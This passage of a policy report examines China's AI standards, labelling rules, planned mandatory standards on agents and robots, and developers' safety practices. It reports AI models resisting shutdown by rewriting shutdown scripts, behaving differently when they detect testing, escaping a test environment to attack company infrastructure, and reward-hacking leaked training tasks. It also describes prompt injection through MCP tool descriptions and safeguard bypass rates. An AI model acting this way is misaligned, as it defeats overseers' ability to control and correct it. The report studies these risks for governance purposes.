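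At the committee's meeting on 31 December 2025, its secretary-general, Wei Kai, gave figures for standards in preparation as of 30 December. In SESEC's English account, 88 had passed working-group review, 52 were pending ministry approval, 18 were under research and 22 were awaiting final approval. The last three figures total 92, so they cannot simply be a breakdown of the 88. These three categories may overlap, or some of the standards may not have gone through working-group review.

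The translation could explain part of the confusion. MIIT approves an industry standard twice, first as a project and later as a finished text. "Pending ministry approval" may refer to projects and "awaiting final approval" to texts. On that reading, only 22 standards were close to publication at the end of 2025, far fewer than 88. That would still be fast for a one-year-old committee. SAC/TC28/SC42, the older national committee, had developed a little over 80 national and industry standards by July 2025.

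MIIT's lists of telecom standards give a better idea of what reaches publication. The list of 54 from early 2026 contains seven with "Artificial intelligence" at the start of their titles, numbered YD/T 7112 to 7118. *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* summarises them:

| Number | Subject |
|---|---|
| YD/T 7112-2026 | Assessing the quality of image datasets |
| YD/T 7113-2026 | Assessing the quality of speech datasets |
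| YD/T 7114-2026 | Platforms that process data for large models |
| YD/T 7115-2026 | Maturity of companies' shared AI platforms |
| YD/T 7116-2026 | Federated learning across devices, local servers and the cloud |
| YD/T 7117-2026 | Security of federated learning, with test methods |
| YD/T 7118-2026 | Making federated learning work across different software |

YD/T 7117, a security standard for federated learning, is the closest of the seven to AI safety. Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, and the standard covers how to protect that process from faults and attackers. The list does not include the drafting committees, but all seven standards probably came from MIIT/TC1, because their titles follow the same pattern as a robot-testing standard that the committee announced as its own.

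On 7 December 2026, MIIT announced a far larger batch of 213 industry standards, 185 of them for telecoms, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部批准《人工智能 产品服务 模型管理平台技术要求》等213项行业标准* (2026). The standard named in the headline sets technical requirements for platforms that manage AI models. Such a platform could help a company track which version of a model it is running, which is useful after an incident, but its main purpose is ordinary engineering.

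National totals are a poor measure of the committee's work. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards. This figure covers the whole country, and it must leave some standards out, because a database that MIIT/TC1 released eight months earlier already contained more than 200 Chinese AI standards.

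The government's own targets also reward quantity. *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), a national guide to AI industry standards that CSET has translated, set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. It also called for more than 1,000 companies to publicise and promote standards. A company can help meet the second target by holding training sessions, even if it doesn't change how it builds AI.

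### Security for the Model Context Protocol

In March 2026, MIIT opened 121 proposed industry standard projects for public comment. One was on security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. The American developer Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and many other companies now use it. An MCP server describes the tools it offers, such as searching a company's files or sending an email. The model chooses a tool and supplies the inputs, and the application passes the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

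An attacker could exploit each step. Someone could hide instructions in a tool's description or in a document the tool returns, and the model might follow them. A server may also have wider access to a company's systems than the task needs. To deal with these problems, a security standard could require proof of each server's identity, limits on each tool's permissions, human confirmation of risky actions, and logging.

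The same controls would also help against an agent that exceeds its permissions even when no attacker is involved. But a standard for MCP alone would not stop an agent that can go around the protocol by running its own code or opening a web browser. The wholesaler's agent, for example, logged into the payment system directly with a stolen password.

The MCP project also has to fit in with TC260's planned standards on agents. The mandatory one, first on a list of 29 projects that 国家标准委 issued in June 2026, will set minimum requirements for the MCP standard. TC260 has also proposed a standard on connecting agents to each other. MIIT can argue that connecting an agent to a tool is a different subject, but the drafters of the two standards will face many of the same questions about identity and permissions.

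### Progress against the 2025 timetable

The March 2025 draft guide gave the committee two to three years to complete its safety standards. By early December 2026, 20 months had passed, and the earliest target date was less than four months away. MIIT also published a draft list of industry standard projects in March 2025, with AI as the first heading (工业和信息化部, 2025).

Risk governance is the only one of the four planned subjects closest to frontier safety that has a finished standard, YD/T 7173-2026. The standard's four grades also partly cover a second subject, risk classification, and its eight properties include explainability. But this is a general duty to make a system explainable, and a frontier standard on interpretability would need much more, namely a method for checking what a model is concealing. The MCP project begins to cover part of the subject of agents.

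The robot-testing standard gives a rough idea of how long the MCP project could take. That standard has a 2024 project number, and the committee had finalised its text by the end of December 2025, so the work took between one and two years. At the same pace, a project that opened for comment in March 2026 would have a final text between spring 2027 and spring 2028, which would meet the committee's timetable with little time to spare. A standard on interpretability or dangerous capabilities would probably take longer, because researchers have not yet agreed on reliable tests.

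## Which AI safety requirements has China made mandatory?

The main mandatory AI standard in force is GB 45438-2025, which requires labels on AI-generated content. A standard on automated driving systems should take effect in July 2027. TC260 is drafting mandatory standards on AI agents and AI companions, and in December 2026 MIIT proposed one on the ethics of humanoid robots. All five cover products that people use directly. The agent standard is closest to frontier safety because it deals with permissions and shutdown, but none of the five is known to limit a model's capabilities.

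### Labels on AI-generated content

SAMR and SAC issued GB 45438-2025 on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September. TC260 and SAMR finalised the text, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The standard covers explicit labels, which are text, sounds or symbols that users can easily notice. It also covers implicit labels, which are in the file's data, where software can read them but most users will not see them.

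The standard requires an explicit label to combine "AI" (or the Chinese term for it) with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". On a picture, the characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for a picture of 1,920 by 1,080. A label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. The implicit label goes into the file's metadata and records that AI produced the content, along with the provider's name or code and a number assigned to the content.

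An inspector can check all of this with simple software, without knowing how the model works. The label does not show whether the content is true or harmful.

### How the standard works with the labelling rules

GB 45438-2025 describes the labels, while the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content set out who must add and check them. CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the Measures in March 2025, to take effect on the same day as the standard. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* calls the standard a complement to the Measures.

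Suppose someone uses an AI service to make a realistic picture of a flood and posts it on a social media platform:

1. The AI service adds a visible label to the picture and an implicit one to its metadata.
2. The user declares that the picture is AI-generated when posting it.
3. The platform checks the metadata. If it finds the implicit label, it tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user has made a declaration, it says the picture may be AI-generated. If it has neither but detects other traces of AI, it marks the picture as suspected AI content.
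4. The platform adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata, so that officials can trace how the picture spread.

When app stores review an app, they must also ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling material. An expert commentary published by Huanqiu describes the result as a closed loop from the source of the content to the people who share it. It also notes that the Measures build on labelling principles in China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar technology.

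The labelling system has gaps. A screenshot of the flood picture is a new file without the original metadata, so the platform would have to rely on the visible label or its own detection. A service may also provide content without a visible label at a user's request if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record for at least six months. The Measures prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so, but a forger could use a model from outside China that doesn't add labels.

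The Standardization Law bans services that fail the labelling standard, and the Measures separately require providers to follow mandatory national standards on labelling. Companies must also submit their labelling material when they file an algorithm or carry out a security assessment. The Measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws and rules.

### Enforcement of the labelling rules

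CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. The first phase targeted missing labels, unfiled models, weak content filters and the poisoning of training data. In July, CAC reported action against more than 26,000 accounts and more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Authorities and platforms also removed nine open-source datasets and over six million pieces of content. Jiangsu province's internet regulator accepted public reports of missing labels, and Huawei's app store added a check on filing and labelling.

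The second phase focused on misuse of AI, such as spreading false information, impersonating others and harming minors. By early September it had led to the removal of 5.61 million pieces of content and action against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to a CAC statement carried by 每日经济新闻. CAC also reported stronger labelling on the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot. The statement listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for products whose operators refused to fix violations.

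These figures show that the authorities are policing AI content on a large scale, but they are weak evidence about the standard. CAC gave no separate count for missing or defective labels. Its published examples mostly concern offensive or deceptive content, which would be illegal even if labelled correctly, and none names a large developer that CAC fined for breaking GB 45438-2025. The app store checks may put more pressure on developers.

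### The mandatory standard on AI agents

SAC approved a project to write a standard for AI agents on 27 June 2026. SAC's notice gives the official English title as "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" and the project number as 20263116-Q-252, where Q marks a future mandatory standard. CAC sponsors the project, and TC260 is the responsible committee. The listed drafters are China Mobile, CESI and the national cyber emergency response team.

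The choice of drafters suggests an emphasis on security, since China Mobile runs a telecom network and the emergency response team deals with cyberattacks. No leading model developer is on the initial list, although DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard behind the chatbot filing. Developers could still contribute through TC260 or the public consultation. The English title also shows whether *anquan* officially means "safety" or "security" here, at least for foreign readers.

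The standard will cover agents offered to the public. An industry newspaper article republished by Xinhua lists four problems that prompted the project: data leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and "intent deviation". The last presumably means that an agent does something other than what its user wanted, such as deleting the only copy of the family photos when told to free up space on a laptop.

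Much of this is ordinary security, but the planned controls on permissions, shutdown and human intervention would also help against loss of control. Published descriptions do not mention tests of whether an agent behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, or whether it tries to prevent its own shutdown. The drafters know about both behaviours, because TC260 describes them in its Framework 3.0.

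Chinese discussion of agents often treats loss of control as a cybersecurity problem. Zhao Jingwu argued in Legal Daily in December 2026 that an out-of-control agent gives attackers an advantage, because it can search for software flaws, guess passwords and write phishing emails continuously, while defenders still depend on people. A standard based on this view might set fairly strict limits on an agent's access to networks and passwords but include little about why the agent went out of control.

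The standard, like the chatbot filing, will not cover agents that a developer uses only internally. It is less clear whether it will cover agents sold only to businesses. Chinese regulators define an agent broadly, as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, so the definition itself would not exclude agents sold only to businesses.

The article says the standard should turn broad safety limits into testable requirements and provide a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access. A new national informatisation plan, which Zhao also discusses, calls for better assessment and filing of agents. If CAC applied the standard to these filings, it could block non-compliant agents before launch. TC260 has also drafted requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance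 with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

The 18-month schedule ends in late December 2027. It is the longest of the 29 in the notice, most of which are 12 or 16 months. Most of the other projects revise existing standards for machinery, so this one probably has more time because its subject is new rather than because it is a low priority.

### Automated driving

MIIT led work on the automated driving standard under a plan from SAC. Yicai published the ministry's notice on the final draft, which was open for comment from 17 to 24 June 2026. SAC then approved a standard on this subject in its August batch. The draft proposed a start date of 1 July 2027, about 11 months after approval.

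According to Xinhua, the draft of "Intelligent and connected vehicles – Safety requirements for automated driving systems" (translated title) contains technical requirements for the system and "assurance requirements", which seem to concern how the manufacturer manages safety. It describes three checks: an inspection of the assurance measures, an inspection of the system's safety file, and tests to confirm the results. It also sets rules for deciding when two systems are similar enough to count as the same type.

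Combining tests with a review of the manufacturer's records makes sense because a driving system will meet far more traffic situations than anyone can stage on a test track. An inspector can watch a car brake for a pedestrian, but has to read the records to learn how it handled rarer situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Because the records come from the manufacturer, tests are needed to confirm them.

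The explanation for the project also indicates what officials look for before making a requirement mandatory. It cites China's strong industrial base, maturing technology, reasonable expected costs and benefits, and solid research. Carmakers had years of experience with driver assistance before Yicai reported the field's first mandatory national standard in January 2026.

### Humanoid robots

MIIT's newest proposals are at a much earlier stage. 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice dated 2 December, asks for comments from 3 to 9 December on nine proposed projects to draft or revise mandatory national standards. Xinhua names three of them, on the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoid robots.

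The first two deal with familiar dangers, such as electric shocks or a heavy arm hitting someone. The ethics project is more unusual. MIIT wants minimum rules for robots that keep older people company, look after children or work in public services. According to Xinhua, the planned requirements include:

- a continuous indication that the machine is a robot
- the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact
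- limits on emotional companionship, and a single control that turns off the emotional mode
- a ban on encouraging users to become emotionally dependent
- encryption of biometric data, and permanent deletion of all data when the robot is scrapped
- a unique code for each robot that nobody can alter

Some of these rules are easy to inspect. For example, a tester can press the control and see whether the emotional mode stops. A ban on encouraging emotional dependence is harder to inspect because the tester has to distinguish manipulation from friendly conversation. The drafters will need to define specific behaviours that inspectors can verify, or drop the vaguer rules.

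In June 2026, MIIT also proposed lower-level industry standards for humanoid robots in electrical substations and appliance factories, Xinhua reported. Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points in a substation, so the substation standard is meant to help operators use legged robots. The factory standard would measure how well robots do their jobs. Both would mainly help companies buy and compare robots, while the proposed mandatory standards for the same machines would protect people near them.

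The ministry that leads a project therefore doesn't determine the standard's legal force. MIIT sponsors 21 of the 29 mandatory projects in SAC's June notice, mostly for farm machinery and woodworking machines, and CAC sponsors only the one on agents. SESEC reported in 2024 that MIIT had also released two mandatory standards on location and time data collected by connected vehicles. MIIT therefore has access to the mandatory procedure, even if it leaves frontier safety to industry standards.

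### From project to force

| Mandatory standard | Lead body | Position in early December 2026 | Time to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated content | TC260 | In force since 1 September 2025 | About a year from the public draft of September 2024; six months from publication |
| Automated driving systems | MIIT | Approved in August 2026 | Proposed start on 1 July 2027, a year after the final draft |
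| AI companions | TC260 | In drafting | Approval expected in April 2027, then a transition period |
| AI agents | CAC, through TC260 | In drafting since June 2026 | Probably two to two and a half years from project approval, so the second half of 2028 |
| Ethics of humanoid robots | MIIT | Proposed, awaiting project approval | No date; probably not before 2028 |

The estimate for agents assumes that the drafters finish on time and that companies then get six to 11 months to prepare, as with labelling and automated driving. SAC could give the drafters more time, or shorten the transition if agents caused a serious incident.

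The labelling standard moved quickly for reasons that may not apply to a standard for agents. Companies already had a general duty to label deepfakes, the technical changes it required were modest, and the regulators wanted the standard and the Measures to start together. An agent standard may require developers to redesign how their products store passwords, ask for permission and respond to a stop command.

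### What the mandatory subjects have in common

Each standard applies to something an official can identify, whether a generated picture, a car, a robot, or an agent on sale to the public, and somebody is clearly responsible for it. By contrast, a developer could dispute whether a model counts as "frontier" unless the standard defined the term by computing power or performance.

The requirements can also be tested repeatably, some more than others. Two inspectors measuring the same label should get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a robot encourages emotional dependence. The automated driving standard falls between these cases because part of the assessment depends on experts reading the manufacturer's file.

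The public already recognises the harms, such as fraud, crashes, data leaks and injuries. However, officials have not always waited for widespread damage. MIIT is already proposing rules on emotional attachment to humanoid robots, though few Chinese households have one. Agents are also new. A lack of past disasters therefore need not prevent a mandatory standard on frontier risks, provided that officials find the danger credible and can say what companies should do about it.

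A standard can also become mandatory before the technology it covers has settled. SAC's June notice includes a project to replace a 2024 recommended standard on fitting orthopaedic braces with a mandatory one within 12 months. Fitting braces is a conventional service and much simpler to test than any AI model, but the project shows that the authorities can act quickly once a usable text exists.

### How well frontier risks fit

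Frontier risks meet some of these conditions better than others:

| Risk | Definite product | Repeatable test | Recognised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | A model or agent | Yes, for set tasks; the pass mark is difficult | Yes |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A model | Partly; good tests need experts and careful handling | Yes |
| Failure to stop on command | An agent | Yes, under ordinary conditions | Yes |
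| Hidden goals or deception of testers | A model, often before release | No reliable test yet | Disputed, though developers have seen examples in tests |

Cyberattack ability suits a standard test fairly well, because a tester can give a model copies of vulnerable software and count how many it breaks into. But a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that needs to fix them. This makes a pass mark much harder to set than for a braking test, where a higher score is better. A standard would have to specify which abilities are too dangerous to release, or require safeguards that depend on who is using the model.

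There is little disagreement about the harm from weapons, but publishing test questions about them is a problem because anyone can read a mandatory standard free online. Detailed questions about making a pathogen could help someone trying to make one, and developers could train their models to refuse those exact questions. The standard could instead describe the test method and let approved laboratories keep the questions secret. That would work only if regulators trusted the laboratories and developers could challenge a result.

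A requirement to stop on command is probably the easiest to make mandatory. A tester could give an agent a long task, send the stop command at different points and measure how long it keeps acting. Giving the agent access to the shutdown script and a reason to finish its task would make the test more relevant to frontier safety, because the tester could see whether the agent interferes with the command. Even then, a pass would not prove that the agent would stop outside the test.

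Hidden goals and deception are the hardest risks to cover with a standard test, because models can detect when they are being tested. The automated driving standard suggests a partial solution. Inspectors could examine a developer's safety file, including its training methods, internal tests and any incidents, and then repeat some of the tests. The developer would have to explain why it considers a model safe, even if nobody could yet measure safety with a single score.

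The comparison with cars is limited because inspectors can check a carmaker's claims against physical tests and years of accident data, but have much less independent evidence about a model's goals. A safety file could become a set of reassuring documents that nobody outside the company can confirm. To avoid this, the standard would need to give inspectors access to the model itself, preferably before release and without the safeguards that normally hide its abilities.

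No mandatory project with this scope is known to have started. If SAC approved one in early 2027 and gave it the same schedule as the agent standard, the resulting standard would probably become binding on developers in 2029.

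## Do Chinese developers follow safety standards that nobody enforces?

Chinese developers follow unenforced safety standards only in part, and they publish little that would let outsiders check. Seventeen companies endorsed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, yet by September 2026 nine leading developers had published safety test results for only 31 of 857 model releases. Since October 2026, ByteDance, DeepSeek and MiniMax have done more about severe risks than the chatbot filing requires. It is hard to attribute this to a Chinese standard, because YD/T 7173-2026, the industry standard on AI risk management, only came into force in November, and the companies had other reasons to act.

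### What 17 companies promised

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed industry group, released the commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of CAICT, MIIT's think tank. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent were among the companies that signed them.

The signatories promised to assess models and services before making them public. They also promised to keep testing a model throughout its life, with "security assessments, red teaming, and alignment checks", as quoted by Zhang and colleagues. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The signatories also agreed to set up a procedure for managing vulnerabilities and fixing them in time.

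For a public chatbot, the promise of an assessment before launch adds little, because the CAC filing already requires one. The promises of continuous red teaming and alignment checks go beyond what the law requires. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) cites an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who said that Chinese rules do not require regular red teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". But these promises have no pass mark, so a company could run a few mild tests and truthfully say that it had kept them.

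An updated version followed in July 2025 at a session of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, convened the session. The new text asks companies to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed this version, but DeepSeek did not.

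A signature mainly shows that a company was willing to be associated with the text, and DeepSeek's not signing turned out to be a poor guide to its conduct. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results. In November 2026, it was the subject of a detailed public assessment of severe risks.

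In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed separate alliance commitments on agent safety, according to AI Safety in China.

### The Seoul commitments

The Chinese commitments closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments. Compliance with them is easier to check because each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them.

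After the July 2025 conference, AI Frontiers concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Their public promise was not enough to make them publish a framework, even though it was easy to check whether they had. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy, so this does not show that Chinese companies are unusually careless about promises.

The record has since improved somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which grades developers on safety, noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks. Reviewers still found that developers, including American companies, gave too little attention to key categories of risk in their disclosures.

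In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese template for such a framework. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release. One red line concerns making it easier to get and spread harmful biological agents. The two organisations intended other developers to adopt the approach but could not require them to.

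DeepSeek published its own systemic risk management policy at the start of December 2026. The policy sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek has not yet shown what it would do if a commercially important model failed those requirements.

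### How little developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives these results:

| Public disclosure | Models | Share |
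|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the specific model, after launch or at an unclear date | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures count only published tests, and companies could have tested many of the other models privately, for example for the CAC filing. The count also starts three years before the AI Safety Commitments and weights every release equally, however small or specialised the model. A better test of the commitments would compare each company's flagship models before and after it signed.

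Even so, the low share means that customers and researchers cannot tell a developer that ran thorough tests from one that ran none, so a careful developer gets little credit for its work.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine developers for its July 2026 grades, and five completed the survey. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, but neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

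### CAICT's tests

CAICT has tested Chinese models against its AI Safety Benchmark since 2024. The original version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. Companies take part through the AIIA. According to ChinAI, this cooperation helps CAICT update its tests more regularly than other Chinese evaluators do.

In July 2025, CAICT released a test of 15 models that write code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Zhang and colleagues note that one concern was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. This is close to a frontier risk because it concerns what the model enables someone to do.

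CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to submit their models. It also removes much of the pressure to improve, because a customer who reads that two of 15 coding models are high-risk cannot tell which two to avoid.

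Besides frontier risks, version 2.0 of the benchmark, from February 2026, added tests for agents and for particular settings, such as energy and transport. AI Safety in China found that the results CAICT published during 2025 had covered only false output and the security of coding models.

The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This finding is more useful than another count of offensive answers because an agent can delete someone's files without writing anything offensive. The results provide little evidence about whether a model would deceive its testers.

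CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests included ones for coding models, smartphones with AI functions and the platforms companies use to develop large models. Companies can show their certificates to customers. But registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away, and good results from those that register may overstate the market's overall safety.

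### A second benchmark, closer to the filing

In July 2026 another institute under the ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a benchmark for generative AI. The benchmark's six subjects are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It combines automated stress tests with human checks, and also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

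The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard used for the chatbot filing. The match is probably deliberate, and the centre said it wanted a standard testing platform to support industrial compliance. It therefore seems to be building a tool to help companies show that they meet the requirements CAC already checks.

If so, companies will probably have more reason to use this benchmark than the frontier tests in CAICT's, because a good score on it could help them launch a product. The national standard does not specifically cover frontier risks, so the ministry's own institutes could draw developers' attention towards ordinary content risks, even though one of them has designed tests for frontier risks.

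### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models whether or not their developers ask. Its first report covered models from 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

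The platform's risk index takes account of both what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Capability tests might measure how well it finds software flaws, while safety tests measure how often it refuses to help an attacker. An index of this kind can rise even when a model's safeguards improve. Suppose it simply multiplied a model's capability score by the share of safety tests it fails. A model that scored 40 on capability and failed half the safety tests would get 20. If its successor scored 80 and failed 40%, the index would rise to 32.

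Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026, which AI Safety in China published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. In August, AI Safety in China published Concordia AI's announcement that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings could be true if safeguards improved in the spring but did not keep up with the models' new capabilities by the summer. The platform's version 2.0 also launched on 19 July, before the August update, so changes in the method may account for part of the rise.

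The difference between misuse and loss of control fits the incentives in China. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous or illegal requests because the filing process includes refusal tests, and some of that training probably carries over to requests for help with a cyberattack. No Chinese regulator is known to test whether a model resists being shut down. But the same difference could appear without any Chinese rule, because the sample also includes foreign developers and refusals are technically easier to train and measure than honesty under pressure.

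The reports cannot show what effect a standard had. Leading Chinese developers all faced the same Chinese texts at about the same time, so there are no similar companies to compare them with. Signatories chose to sign, and may already have been more interested in safety. Developers also copy safety methods from foreign research, which would improve their scores whatever TC260 or MIIT published. Benchmarks test a model's behaviour, but much of YD/T 7173-2026 is about how a company organises its work, so a company could introduce every audit in the standard without changing its score.

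### An outside assessment of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one developer more closely. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its predecessor from April and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

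| Risk | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work |
| Chemical | It knows a lot of chemistry, but does not match the strongest models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | It avoids persuading people on harmful topics more often than its predecessor, but less often than the other models |
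| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

The model was less capable than the best available models in all five areas. It was much safer than its predecessor, but its safeguards were still fragile. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. This weakness is common elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

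Guardrails matter less for an open-weight model because anyone can download it and run it without them. For people who do, the 40% figure is more relevant than the 12% figure. A standard that tested only the developer's own guarded service would miss this difference.

The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, so it could behave better or worse in ordinary use. The testers had only an outside customer's access and could not inspect the model's internal workings. The report came out on 26 November. If "0813" stands for 13 August, that was more than three months after DeepSeek finished this version, too late to help early users decide whether to trust it.

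A commissioned assessment is still strong evidence that DeepSeek was willing to accept public criticism on severe risks, but much weaker evidence that Chinese standards persuaded it to do so. "Systemic risk" is a term from the European Union's AI Act, and the five areas largely match the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. As Zhang and colleagues explain, that code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding EU duties. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European regulators or customers.

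### Why companies comply

This mixed record has two main explanations. Companies may follow state-backed texts early because they expect a regulator, customer or tender to require them later, or they may do little more than what a regulator checks.

Conversations at the 2026 World AI Conference support the view that companies do what regulators check. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from the conference and related events (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reported that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers followed government rules and already found them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, and contacts close to the regulators described safety mostly in terms of security and control of information.

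This testimony is informed, but Graylin does not name the people or say how many held each view. Some also had an interest in the argument, because they blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. Paul Triolo left the same conference with a more favourable impression, especially of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The laboratory builds and evaluates models, but Triolo saw little sign that it could legally demand access to another company's model before release.

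Staff numbers are consistent with Graylin's account. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that project leads wanted senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies saw slowing development as too costly. The estimate is informal, and CMLKevin and Sun have a reason to stress the shortage because they are seeking funding and partners for their own safety work.

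The training environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model show what companies may neglect when nobody checks. In two thirds of them, the records of past code changes leaked information about the practice tasks. Because agents are rewarded for success on these tasks, they can learn to look up the answer instead of solving the problem. A content test before launch would not catch this habit of cheating, which could matter a great deal once the agent has access to real systems.

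The idea that companies act early fits the events of late 2026 better. In October, ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness, which would be the first at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that Seed wanted to recruit ten researchers and promised a long-term investment. Ten people is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, but it would be at least as large as the entire alignment staff that CMLKevin and Sun attribute to a typical competitor.

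MiniMax had a more direct reason to act, one that did not depend on a standard. Ma reports that the company's own tests showed its new M4 model could break out of an isolated test environment and attack the company's infrastructure, and that MiniMax strengthened its systems in response. It also left some capabilities out of the public release and offered them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. China's new export controls on AI may also have influenced the choice of domestic partners.

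The view that developers do only what regulators check explains most of their routine behaviour, including why they publish little and have small safety teams. It does not explain why DeepSeek would pay for tests that no Chinese regulator is known to require. Fear of future rules, foreign law and danger to the company can all lead a developer to do more, but they affect the largest developers most. A smaller company that sells only in China and builds less capable models has little reason to follow standards that nobody enforces.

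Developers will probably respond similarly to YD/T 7173-2026. They can easily adopt the parts that match what they already do, but independent audits would cost more and could reveal problems that a company would rather keep private. The declarations that companies must publish under the Standardization Law should eventually show which of them claim to follow the standard, but only the audits could show how seriously they follow it.

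## What could turn the planned standards into enforceable duties?

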